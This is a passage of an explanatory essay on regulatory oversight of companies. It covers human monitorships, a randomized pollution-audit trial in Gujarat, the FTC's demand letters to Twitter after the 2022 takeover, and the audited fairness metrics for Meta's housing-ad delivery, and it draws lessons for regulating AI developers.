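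Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor, has studied monitorships for more than a decade. Her work explains what monitors do, how they differ from auditors and ordinary lawyers, and where their loyalties can conflict. In *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023), she argues for telling the public how monitorships turn out, because outsiders cannot judge them when the reports are confidential. Her research can show why a monitorship might work or fail, but not the average effect on repeat offenses, since measuring that would require comparable companies without monitors.

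Better records alone would not be enough to tell whether monitors work, because prosecutors send monitors to the companies that worry them most. Suppose these companies have a 20 percent chance of offending again, and a monitor reduces it to 15 percent. If companies without monitors reoffend 8 percent of the time, a simple comparison would make monitors look harmful even though they prevented a quarter of the expected repeat offenses. Monitors may also uncover violations that would have stayed hidden, which would raise the recorded rate. Prosecutors could avoid the first problem by assigning monitors at random among borderline cases, but they have never run such a trial.

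### The Gujarat audit trial

Environmental auditing offers much better evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new auditing system and left the other 240 under the ordinary one.

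The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the plants in the new system, so those plants could no longer choose their own. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of each auditor's readings at the same plants, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

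Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one but kept filing false readings under the ordinary one. This shows that they could measure pollution accurately, but that the ordinary system in effect paid them not to.

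Plants in the new system also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants on an index that combines air and water pollutants. This average effect was modest and came mostly from the heaviest polluters. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its severest penalties for extreme violations. Honest audits probably would have achieved little if nobody had acted on the results.

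The trial has two main limitations as a model for AI. First, the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the results do not show how much random assignment, central payment and back-checks each contributed. Second, smokestack emissions have a legal limit and an accepted method of measurement. Someone who instead has to judge whether a privacy program is "effective" could be honest and still miss problems, as PwC may have done at Facebook.

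### Designing the job for an AI system

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in industries such as aviation, finance and medical software. Public bodies did more of the checking where the possible harm was severe, the risks uncertain, the information sensitive and the companies' claims expensive to verify. The paper recommends that public bodies also take part directly in safety-critical AI tests, particularly those requiring access to a model's internals. Private firms, under public oversight, could handle governance and security audits, and tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. The study describes who does the checking in each industry but doesn't measure how well it works, so it supports any one arrangement less strongly than the Gujarat trial supports the package it tested.

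**Payment.** The developer should pay for the checker but not control the payment. A settlement could require it to fund an account from which an independent administrator pays the checker. Gray considered whether a similar plan would conflict with the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, which restricts what federal agencies may do with money that does not come from Congress. In 2004 congressional auditors found that the Small Business Administration had broken the Act by making lenders pay for reviews that the agency had a duty to perform. Gray argues that the FTC has no such duty, and that an order may make a company pay for work that prevents further violations. For a chatbot, a fixed fee for each test would be better than a flat annual sum, because a developer that releases more changes would then pay for more checking.

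Random assignment needs a pool of qualified firms without conflicts of interest, and for advanced AI that pool may be very small. If only five firms can do the work and three already advise the developer, only two are eligible, and the developer can disqualify one of those by hiring it. The regulator should therefore set the list of eligible firms before the settlement becomes public and require firms to disclose their work for all major developers. If so few firms remain, a public body may have to run the most sensitive tests itself. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of staff for AI auditing.

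**Rotation.** A checker that expects reappointment has a reason to please whoever makes that decision, but a new firm may need months to learn how the product's models, filters and routing fit together. A fixed, non-renewable term of perhaps three years would reduce the incentive to please, and a few months' overlap between firms would give the new one time to learn the product. The outgoing firm should hand over its test code and working papers to its successor, and the regulator should have access to them throughout. A 2014 FTC settlement with the auto lender Consumer Portfolio Services gave agency staff similar access to an outside monitor's papers and employees.

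**Technical skill.** An accounting firm can verify that a developer ran the agreed test before every release, but judging whether the test would catch encouragement of self-harm requires clinicians and people who know how to provoke failures in a model. The contract should name those specialists and require the regulator's approval to replace them, since a firm can win the work with its senior experts and then send junior staff. A fixed measure makes the task easier, as with Guidehouse's checks of Meta's housing ads, but someone independent still has to choose the measure. The FTC kept similar control in a 2017 order against Upromise, a college-savings company, which required FTC approval of the assessor and of the assessment's scope and design.

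Suppose the checker reports that the chatbot fails on 2 percent of dangerous prompts, and a second team back-checks this with 1,000 fresh prompts of the same kind. The team should see about 20 failures if the report is right and about 40 if the true rate is 4 percent. Investigating whenever there are 30 or more failures would catch the false report about 95 percent of the time and wrongly flag an accurate one about one time in fifty. With only 100 prompts, the expected numbers would be two and four, too close to tell an honest checker from a careless or corrupt one.

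The second team must test the same version as the first. Otherwise the developer can blame any difference in results on an update, which may be the real cause. The settlement should require the developer to keep a working copy of each tested version. A copy cannot preserve everything, because a chatbot that searches the web will find different pages a month later. To test features like web search, the second team would have to run its prompts on the same day as the first, through ordinary customer accounts that the developer cannot recognize.

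## Making and answering a demand: Twitter and the FTC, 2022 to 2023

An outside checker reports on a schedule, so a regulator that becomes worried between reports has to question the company directly. The FTC was in that position with Twitter for more than a year. The first assessment under the 2022 order was due in July 2023, but Ernst & Young, the accounting firm Twitter had hired to produce it, resigned in February 2023 without delivering a report. Until a replacement completed the assessment, the agency depended on the press and on what the company and its former employees told it.

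### The clause and the answer

Under Part XIII of the order, the FTC can demand sworn answers, records and depositions by letter, and the company has fourteen days from receiving the letter to comply. The order doesn't require the commissioners to vote before staff send it. The person who signs the answer gives their name and title and takes a personal risk, so they will probably want to question the engineers first. As with Facebook, the FTC can use the discovery rules to subpoena outsiders, which helps when the people who know the answer have left the company.

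One FTC letter to Twitter contained 27 requests with more than 100 subparts, according to X Corp., though fourteen days may be enough time to answer only a single question. The company's lawyer told the agency in December 2022 that Twitter was short of resources to answer. By late January, the FTC was complaining of a "troubling pattern of ongoing delay", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that the House Judiciary Committee reposted. The agency complained in writing but did not sue, so the deadline was less strict in practice than on paper.

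The order has no procedure for objecting to a demand. A company can ask FTC staff for more time or a narrower request, but staff don't have to agree. It can answer in part and explain what it is withholding, at the risk of a penalty lawsuit. Or it can ask the FTC's commissioners to change the order itself, but that is slow when a response is due in two weeks. In July 2023, X tried going to court instead.

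### What the FTC was asking about

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on October 27, 2022. The order required the company to have its new privacy and security program running by November 22, less than four weeks later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.’s Motion for Protective Order* (2023) describes those weeks, drawing mostly on the sworn testimony of five former employees.

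Layoffs on November 4 cut the workforce by about half. Within days, the chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, the chief information security officer, Lea Kissner, and the chief compliance officer, Marianne Fogarty, resigned. They were the last members of the committee responsible for keeping the company's data practices in line with the order. Nearly half of the security, governance, risk and compliance team also left. The FTC wrote to the company on November 10. It also said publicly that it was "tracking recent developments at Twitter with deep concern", as MediaPost's *House Judiciary Committee Subpoenas FTC Over Twitter Probe* reports.

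Kieran testified that the firings and layoffs left nobody responsible for about 37 percent of the controls in the privacy program. A control is a safeguard, such as a rule about who may open a database, and its "owner" is the employee who makes sure it works. Kissner estimated that about half of the security controls had no owner. Both figures are estimates by departed executives, and the FTC did not measure them itself. A control without an owner has not necessarily failed. Software that blocks unauthorized logins keeps running for a while, but a review that an employee must carry out stops. A regulator that hears such figures therefore has good reason to ask which controls are still working.

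Several episodes in the testimony bear directly on duties in the order:

- The order requires a risk assessment before any new product that handles personal information. Kieran said that the relaunch of Twitter Blue, which sold verification badges, moved so fast that the security and privacy review did not follow the company's own process. The company suspended the product a day after launch because buyers were impersonating other people.
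- In December, Musk had servers moved between data centers. Company policy was to wipe data before a server left a center, but staff had only days or weeks for the job and moved the servers unwiped.
- An employee saw a text message from Musk directing that an executive assistant get access to certain systems immediately, and that anybody standing in the way lose their job. The order requires controls on access to user data.

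Musk had also told staff that he was "the single person responsible" for compliance, and asked them to bring security incidents straight to him. The FTC gave this as a reason for wanting to depose him. X replied that he had only a high-level supervisory role, and that the FTC had not yet deposed any current employees. The U.S. Department of Justice said this was because nearly everyone identified as a point person for privacy or security had left before the FTC could talk to them.

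This evidence comes from a brief filed by X's opponent, and all five witnesses had left the company, so it doesn't establish that X broke the order. But it explains the increase in letters after the sale without assuming a political motive, though there could have been one as well.

### Letters and separate requests

X based much of its case on the number of demands. In its July 2023 motion, it counted 16 demand letters since the takeover, compared with about 28 in the previous decade (Fortune, 2023). Other counts in the dispute seem incompatible with that one. A House committee found more than 350 specific demands in 12 letters (The Washington Times, 2023). The *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), which decided the motion that November, cites a declaration in which X's lawyer counted 17 letters.

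| Count | Period | Letters | Separate requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| House report, in The Washington Times | November 2022 to March 2023 | 12 | More than 350 |
| X's motion, in Fortune | October 2022 to July 2023 | 16 | Not given |
| Lawyer's declaration, in the ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | October 2022 to July 2023 | 17 | More than 200 |
| 2026 petition by X Corp., background section | Since October 2022 | "More than two hundred" | Not given |
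| The same petition, section on burdens | To mid-2023 | About one every two weeks | More than 200 |

The two hundred are almost certainly separate requests, not separate letters. X Corp. writes in its petition that it answered more than two hundred "demand letters" and produced more than 22,000 documents. Twelve pages later it repeats both figures but calls the two hundred "demands for information and documents". From the takeover to mid-July 2023, one letter every two weeks comes to 18 or 19, close to the lawyer's figure of 17, while two hundred letters would have meant more than five a week.

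The House report probably reached its figure of 350 demands by counting the subparts of a smaller number of letters. A single letter had more than 100 subparts, so the number of "demands" depends mostly on whether the person counting includes them. The number of letters isn't a much better measure of burden. An agreement that caps the number of demands should define what counts as one, or the regulator can stay under the cap by sending fewer, longer letters.

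After the takeover, the FTC sent sixteen letters in eight and a half months. That is about 23 a year, eight times the average for the previous decade, but that average includes long quiet periods. The FTC had sent about fifteen letters over roughly two years while investigating the misuse of phone numbers that led to the 2022 order, so the rate after the takeover was about three times the rate during that investigation.

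### The dispute over overreach

X objected most strongly to a letter of December 13, 2022. Eleven days earlier, journalists had begun publishing the "Twitter Files", a series about the company's past moderation decisions. It drew on internal messages that Musk had let them examine. In the letter, FTC staff told the company to identify "all journalists and other members of the media" to whom it had given any type of access to its internal communications or files. Staff named four of the journalists and asked why, how and for how long the company had given access, and who had made the decision.

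X Corp. argues that FTC staff never gave a legitimate privacy reason, and infers that they wanted to intimidate the new owner. Thirteen states led by Iowa repeated the charge in their comments on the company's petition, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses*. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the agency was investigating whether Twitter had disclosed users' private communications to the journalists. Jim Jordan, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, called that explanation "pretextual at best", MediaPost reports. Khan later told his committee that Twitter held sensitive data on 150 million Americans, including private messages (as quoted in CyberScoop's *FTC faces pressure from Twitter, Republicans over privacy investigation*).

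Later testimony supports Khan's concern. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Musk reportedly told staff to give one journalist "full access to everything at Twitter". The company assigned the journalist a laptop and an internal account, and planned to grant more privileges than an average employee had. Longtime security employees intervened, and the journalist instead worked through staff, who may have looked things up for the journalist. In February 2024 Khan wrote to Jordan that employees "took appropriate measures to protect consumers' private information", according to MediaPost's *Twitter Staff Defied Musk To Protect Users' Privacy, FTC Says*. Bloomberg's *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024) reported that the agency had concluded the employees prevented a breach of the order, though its investigation was still open.

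The FTC did not have that testimony when it sent the letter, but the Twitter Files showed that outsiders were reading internal documents, so it was reasonable to ask whether those documents included users' private messages. But the letter's wording went further. "Any type of access" would cover a reporter who saw one printed email containing no user data, and the company's purpose in inviting reporters has little to do with whether their accounts could open private messages. Staff could have asked which systems each outsider could reach, requested the access logs, and asked for names in a second letter only if the logs showed a problem.

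Other requests drew similar complaints. X said that a question about selling office equipment had no connection with user data, but the government replied that staff wanted to know whether the company had erased its computers before selling them. That is a sensible question after mass layoffs. The Washington Times describes a request for internal communications "relating to Elon Musk", which is harder to defend. Musk ran the privacy program, so some of those messages would matter, but he also owned the company and ran the rest of it, so the request would also cover messages unrelated to privacy.

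The dispute also concerned Ernst & Young. David Roque, a partner there, testified that he "felt as if the FTC was trying to influence the outcome" before the work began. He said FTC staff suggested they expected the firm to find deficiencies and gave it a list of procedures, almost as if they were handing over parts of its audit program. X called this witness tampering.

The government answered with other parts of the same deposition. At a December 2022 meeting, FTC staff had said only that they expected a report by the deadline. In January they said they would be surprised if the report had no negative results in certain areas, given what Twitter itself had told them. Roque agreed that the conversations focused on getting appropriate information about whether the program worked. He had little experience with regulators and had never done a similar assessment. The order did not bar staff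 from talking to the assessor, and X had told the assessor's firm that it could talk to staff without X present.

Roque also gave reasons for the resignation that had nothing to do with the FTC. Ernst & Young had planned to start on site in January, but Twitter said it lacked the resources and eventually offered March 15. The firm's main contact at Twitter changed six times in two months. Ernst & Young also needed a Twitter manager to sign a letter vouching for the information the firm received, and by February it doubted that anyone could.

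X's tampering charge is weak, because the firm left over Twitter's disarray and never wrote a report that pressure could have distorted. Roque's discomfort is still worth taking seriously. It is useful for FTC staff to direct an assessor to controls without owners, which someone working from management's list might miss. But once staff say which findings would surprise them, a negative report becomes less convincing, because the company can say that the agency ordered it. Staff would do better to send the assessor their concerns in writing, copy the company, and leave out the results they expect. The replacement, FTI Consulting, found no material noncompliance in the assessment that X Corp. quotes, but that assessment covers a period starting in May 2023, which excludes the disputed months.

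### Why the court refused to intervene

X asked the court to end or change the 2022 order and to halt Musk's deposition. If the judge would not do that yet, X asked for documents from the FTC to support its accusations. X relied on Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a court relieve a party from a judgment when continuing to apply it is "no longer equitable". X argued that the FTC's conduct since the takeover was the changed circumstance that justified relief.

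Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied all of X's requests on November 16, 2023, the day of the hearing. He ruled that X had challenged the wrong order. The court's own order imposed the penalty, required Twitter to consent to a new FTC order and gave the Justice Department access to certain documents. The duties X wanted to escape, including answering demand letters, come from the FTC's order, which "has life and legal force because it is an FTC order". Rule 60(b) covers a court's own orders, and even if Hixson had "completely vaporized" his, X would still have had to answer the demand letters. He also refused X's request for documents from the FTC because they could not cure a purely legal flaw.

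The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether the FTC overreached. The government had also argued that the FTC's questions couldn't count as a changed circumstance because Twitter had agreed to them in the settlement, but Hixson did not need to decide that.

Hixson's reasoning leaves a judge very little control over an individual letter. He wrote that the court was not supervising the FTC's enforcement of its own order, and that he did not see how he could stop the deposition. At the hearing, X said that what it really wanted was protection from contempt. Hixson replied that he could enforce only the literal terms of the court's order, so contempt would apply to little beyond the Justice Department's document rights. Even a milder remedy the government had mentioned, telling the FTC to follow the agreement, seems unavailable under this reasoning.

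A company still has two ways to get before a judge. It can petition the Commission to change its order and, if the Commission refuses, ask a court whether the refusal was arbitrary and capricious. That standard favors the agency, and the court reviews the order as a whole. The company can also refuse a demand and defend itself when the government sues for penalties. If it wins, the order expires on its original date. If it loses, it faces penalties and another twenty years of oversight, counted from the date of the complaint. Few companies would take that risk over one badly worded question, so staff can probably get answers to some requests that a judge would have narrowed.

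Congress partly filled the gap by subpoenaing the FTC and publishing the agency's letters. Legislators can expose a bad demand, but they tend to do so for companies they care about, so a less prominent company under an identical order could not count on their help.

### Testing a demand for the records of one update

Regulators can avoid much of this trouble by checking a demand before they send it. Suppose that the chatbot developer under the self-harm settlement changes its routing on March 3, so that a cheaper model handles more conversations. The settlement requires it to test the whole chatbot before each release, and to write a review if failures rise by more than half a percentage point. On March 4 the regulator writes:

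> This request concerns the routing change that reached users on March 3. We want to know whether you tested it as paragraph (a) requires and whether paragraph (c) required a written review.
>
> 1. By March 6, state when you released the change, what share of users received it and who approved it. Confirm that you have kept a working copy of the chatbot from before and after the change.
>
> 2. By March 18, send the results of the agreed test for both versions, with every failed prompt and response.
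>
> 3. By March 18, send the written review, including any safeguard you rejected and why. If you did not write one, explain how you decided you didn't need one.
>
> 4. By April 3, send messages from February 17 to March 10 in which the person who approved the change, or anyone who objected to it, discussed its effect on self-harm.
>
> The employee responsible for releases must swear to the answers.

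**Link to a duty.** Staff should be able to name the clause behind each item and describe an answer that would suggest a violation. Here, missing test results would suggest a breach of (a), and a rise from 2 to 2.7 percent without a review a breach of (c). The messages in item 4 fall under a clause like the one in Twitter's order that requires the company to keep records that cast doubt on its compliance. Stating the reason in the letter also helps staff spot questions that don't serve it. If FTC staff had written that they wanted to know whether journalists saw private messages, they might have noticed that asking about Musk's purpose didn't help them find out. When an insider's tip prompts the letter, the regulator can cite the clause and leave out the tip.

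To keep the request proportionate, the letter covers only one update and three weeks of messages. If it asked for "all updates in the last six months", a developer that makes twenty changes a week would have to gather more than 500 sets of records, and the regulator would have to read them. It is better for the regulator to start with one update and widen the inquiry if the answers reveal problems. For example, if the developer skipped a required review, a second letter could reasonably cover every routing change that quarter.

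A single fourteen-day deadline would not suit all of this material. In fourteen days the developer would release another forty changes and might delete the old version unless told to keep it, so item 1 allows only two days. The test results should already exist, because the developer had to run the test before release, and fourteen days gives the employee who swears to them time to check them. Searching messages and removing legal advice takes longer.

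**Confidentiality.** The failed prompts are, in effect, instructions for getting dangerous answers out of the chatbot. In its letter, the regulator should name the staff who may see them and explain how it will store them. It should not promise more confidentiality than it can deliver, since the FTC's letters to Twitter became public in a congressional report. For the most dangerous prompts, staff could inspect the records at the developer's office without taking copies. The regulator requests test conversations instead of real ones, so it does not receive users' private messages.

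**A route of appeal.** The model demand fails this test if it rests on an order like Twitter's, and rewording the letter can't fix that. The settlement should give the company three working days to take any objections to someone outside the investigating team, such as a court-appointed referee, who would rule within a week. Meanwhile the company would preserve everything and answer the items it doesn't dispute. This developer might well challenge item 4, arguing that employees will stop putting objections in writing if they expect a regulator to read them. The referee could let the developer replace the objectors' names with job titles, and order it to reveal a name only if the regulator shows why it needs to interview that person.

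## Measuring whether an algorithm complies: Meta's housing ads

A regulator can use a demand letter to find out what a company did about an update, but someone must still judge whether the result was acceptable. In a 2022 settlement over housing ads, the Justice Department and Meta agreed to judge this by fixed numerical thresholds. Meta had to build a system that makes the people who see a housing ad resemble, by sex and race, the people the advertiser chose to reach. Every four months, it had to prove that enough of its ads met the thresholds.

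### The charge and the settlement

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram picks an audience, such as adults living near Cleveland, and Meta's algorithms choose which of those adults see the ad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* summarizes the allegation that Meta used information related to users' sex and race to predict which ads would interest them. The government said that housing ads therefore reached a different mix of people than advertisers had targeted, in violation of the Fair Housing Act, the federal ban on housing discrimination.

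Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act allowed at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case. Meta paid more than 40,000 times as much in the FTC's privacy case. A judge entered the agreement as a final judgment on June 27, 2022, so despite its title it works like a consent decree. It put Meta's ad targeting and delivery under court oversight for the first time, through June 27, 2026.

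The parties signed the settlement before they had agreed on a target. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) gave them until mid-December to negotiate the compliance metrics, with monthly meetings about Meta's test results. If they had failed, the settlement would have lapsed at the end of the year and the government could have returned to litigation. They needed a short extension and finished in January 2023. This order let the government see what the system could do before it accepted a number, but the targets probably reflect what Meta expected to achieve, since nobody would derive a figure like 91.7 percent from the Fair Housing Act.

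Some of Meta's duties needed no metric. It had to stop offering a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. It also had to show the Justice Department any new targeting option for housing ads thirty days before adding it, and if they disagreed, it needed the court's approval. The FTC's privacy orders against Facebook and Twitter give it no comparable power to hold back a product.

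### How the system changes who sees an ad

Meta calls its invention the Variance Reduction System. Its engineers explain the design in a paper by Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. For each housing ad, the system goes through five steps:

1. It identifies the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past thirty days. People count in proportion to how many ads they saw, so someone who saw 600 counts twenty times as much as someone who saw 30.
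2. Once the ad is running, the system counts its impressions, the times it appears on somebody's screen. The eligible users who see it at least once are the actual audience.
3. It breaks both audiences down by sex and race. Users give their sex in their profiles. Meta has no record of their race, so it estimates this from surname and ZIP code, using census statistics. If the estimate gives a user more than a 50 percent chance of belonging to one group, the user counts as a member. Otherwise the user's race is "unknown". The system also adds random noise to the totals, to stop anyone from working out an individual's race.
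4. It calculates the gap between the two audiences, which the settlement calls the "variance".
5. It changes the ad's bids for particular users in order to narrow the gap.

The last step takes place in an auction. When a space for an ad opens on a user's screen, the ads aimed at that user compete on a score:

> total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality bid

The multiplier is normally 1, and a machine-learning model called the controller decides whether to raise it. The controller receives the direction of the ad's latest gap, such as too few women, and a numerical summary of the user's activity. One version handles sex and another handles race, and the system raises the bid only if both decide to raise it. The increase is large enough to put a housing ad at the top of the auction about 40 percent of the time. In a stronger design, the system also lowers the bid whenever it doesn't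 raise it.

Meta leaves sex and race out of the activity summary, but the controller can correct skew in an ad's delivery only if the summary contains clues to them, and those clues can also cause the skew.

In a two-week test on Meta's live platform, the stronger design reduced the share of ads with a gap above 10 percent by 76 percent for sex and 54 percent for race. In simulation, the reductions had been 92 and 68 percent, so a regulator who relied on those figures would have overestimated the live reductions. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to the demands of running the system live and to a simulator that didn't fully reproduce the auctions.

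### One ad through the formula

Suppose a landlord advertises an apartment and Meta shows the ad 2,000 times to users whose race it can estimate.

| Group | Share of eligible audience | Impressions | Share of impressions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1,360 | 68% | 8 points |
| Black | 20% | 260 | 13% | 7 points |
| Hispanic | 12% | 220 | 11% | 1 point |
| Other | 8% | 160 | 8% | 0 points |

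The gap is half the sum of the differences: ½ × (8 + 7 + 1 + 0) = 8 percent. Halving avoids counting each misplaced impression twice, once for the group that received it and once for the group that should have received it. To close this gap, Meta would have to move 160 impressions, or 8 percent of the total, from White users to Black and Hispanic users.

The calculation for sex is the same. If women make up 52 percent of the eligible audience and receive 55 percent of the impressions, the gap is ½ × (3 + 3) = 3 percent. This ad therefore meets a 5 percent threshold for sex but only a 10 percent threshold for race.

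Even so, Black users received 35 percent fewer impressions than their share of the eligible audience implies. The formula is least sensitive to what happens to small groups. If Meta had shown the ad to nobody in the "Other" group, given those impressions to White users and matched everyone else perfectly, the gap would still be 8 percent, and the ad would count as a success at the 10 percent threshold.

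### The targets and what they leave out

The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) listed the agreed metrics in a letter to the judge. Each metric, called coverage, is the share of housing ads whose gap must not exceed the threshold.

| Ads covered | Measure and threshold | By April 30, 2023 | By August 31, 2023 | By December 31, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
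| | Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% |
| | Race, 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| | Race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| | Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| | Race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| | Race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

The December 2023 targets then applied for the rest of the term. They were looser for race than for sex, and Meta could miss the 5 percent threshold for race on up to 39 percent of its larger ads.

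The metrics exclude ads with fewer than 300 impressions. In 2023 they also covered only ads that started and finished within the same four-month reporting period, so an ad that ran from April into May counted in neither period. From 2024, an ad counted in the period in which it finished. The race calculation excludes users of unknown race, and the sex calculation excludes users of unknown sex.

The compliance targets count every ad equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. The target for race is 81 percent, so 19 percent of ads can miss the threshold. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) used a sample of 32,867 political ads as a stand-in for housing ads and found that the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all impressions. Meta could in theory leave its biggest ads uncorrected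 and still comply. Imana and colleagues raise this possibility without evidence that Meta did it, and suggest separate targets for ads of different sizes.

They also object to counting impressions instead of people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women each account for half the impressions. The formula then gives a gap of zero if the eligible audience is also half men and half women.

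### What Guidehouse checked

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, verified Meta's figures for each period. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department accepted it. Meta sent its report about a month after the period ended, and Guidehouse published its own a month later, so a problem in January might not appear in a Guidehouse report until the end of June.

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first of five reports with that title, describes a two-step check. The first step tested Meta's method. No records of individual users were available for the period, so Guidehouse made up about 10,000 people by pairing surnames and ZIP codes from census data, and assigned them invented ads and impressions. Meta ran its calculation on this synthetic data thirty times, and Guidehouse ran its own version and compared the results.

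In the second step, Guidehouse used a table from Meta covering every housing ad with at least 300 impressions. For each ad, the table gave the impressions by group for the eligible and actual audiences. Guidehouse recalculated each gap and then the coverage.

| Ads covered | Measure and threshold | Jan–Apr 2023 | May–Aug 2023 | Sep–Dec 2023 | Jan–Apr 2024 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
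| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 10% | 87.6% | 93.5% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| | Sex, 5% | 78.1% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| | Race, 10% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| | Race, 5% | 52.1% | 57.6% | 58.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, 10% | 89.7% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| | Sex, 5% | 81.6% | 89.1% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| | Race, 10% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
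| | Race, 5% | 56.7% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in all five periods. Its narrowest margin was 1.2 points, on one of the race targets in late 2023. Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's to the first decimal place every time, but both came from Meta's own table of impressions. The match therefore rules out arithmetic mistakes, but not wrong counts in the table.

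The synthetic data was more informative, showing that the privacy noise could greatly change the result for a single ad. Over Meta's thirty runs, one ad's gap ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 percent, although its impressions never changed. The noise also raised the mean gap from 5.0 to 6.7 percent, making Meta look worse. Guidehouse later identified two situations in which the noise could make Meta look better instead. One is when more ads sit just above a threshold than just below it, which wasn't the case in the fifth period. The other involves ads with few impressions, where Meta replaces any negative count with zero, a practice Guidehouse considered reasonable.

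The cutoff for assigning race mattered even more. With the 50 percent cutoff and no noise, 96 percent of the synthetic ads were within the 10 percent threshold. With a 60 percent cutoff, only 59.5 percent were. Guidehouse accepted Meta's choice because published research and common practice support cutoffs between 50 and 60 percent. The effect on real ads could be much smaller, and the parties would presumably have negotiated different targets for a different cutoff. Still, setting the threshold would constrain a company very little if the company could choose the cutoff.

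The synthetic tests also led Meta to discover a real fault. Meta measures an eligible audience by sampling its members. For its second report, Guidehouse tested a sampler that requested up to 5,000 users and found no bias in whom it picked. According to the third report (Guidehouse, 2024), Meta discovered while following up on the next round of tests that its live system requested 6,000 users and that about 27 percent of samples contained fewer users than requested. One sample in ten contained less than three-quarters of the users requested, ten times the rate that is supposed to trigger an alert at Meta.

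Guidehouse had sampling data for only the last five weeks of the period, so it extrapolated from those weeks and concluded that Meta would have passed anyway. Meta replaced the faulty software in January 2024. The fourth report found that Meta had left some housing ads out of the calculation because advertisers had also labeled them as credit or job ads. Meta still passed when Guidehouse put those ads back.

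If Meta had failed, it would have had plenty of time to recover. Its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice requires Meta to explain the cause and its remedy after one failed period. After two consecutive failures, the parties may begin formal dispute resolution, which includes at least sixty days of talks before the government can go to the judge. With two months for each report, about a year could pass between the start of the problem and a court filing.

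### What an outside test added

Guidehouse compared two calculations of estimated race but did not compare the estimates with anyone's actual race. It received no information about what ads cost. Its two steps did not test whether Meta's impression counts were right, whether more people saw housing ads, or whether anyone found a home as a result.

Imana and colleagues filled some of these gaps by buying ads as ordinary customers. They ran each ad twice, once labeled as a housing ad, which switched the system on, and once without the label. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for hair products, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They built their audiences from North Carolina voter records, which list race. The budget was $20 an ad, or $1,440 for all 36 pairs.

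All 18 ads tested for race had a gap above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it, including 15 that fell below 5 percent. For sex, most of the gaps were already small without the system. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the researchers couldn't see Meta's measurements of the eligible audience. They estimated its makeup by averaging the results of the ads that ran with the system on, so those ads were likely to be close to the estimate.

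The hair-product ad gives more direct evidence. The researchers expected it to go disproportionately to Black women, and without the system, 60 to 65 percent of its impressions went to Black users. When they labeled it as a housing ad, the share fell to 43 or 44 percent. When they labeled it as a job or credit ad, categories to which Meta had voluntarily extended the system, the share was still 55 to 60 percent. This was one ad shown to three audiences, but it suggests the system changed delivery much more where Meta had to meet a court-ordered target.

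With the system on, ads also reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12 percent more. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it, so Meta narrowed the gap partly by showing the ad to fewer people. A settlement could prevent this by adding a second metric, such as a minimum number of people reached for a given budget.

The researchers then tried splitting the $20 equally among four separate campaigns, for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. This usually reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, than Meta's system did. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, so this method can't fully replace Meta's. But it shows that the higher cost came from Meta's design and could have been avoided while still meeting the target. The settlement left the choice of method to Meta, whose design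 passed the extra cost on to advertisers.

### After the settlement, and the lesson for AI

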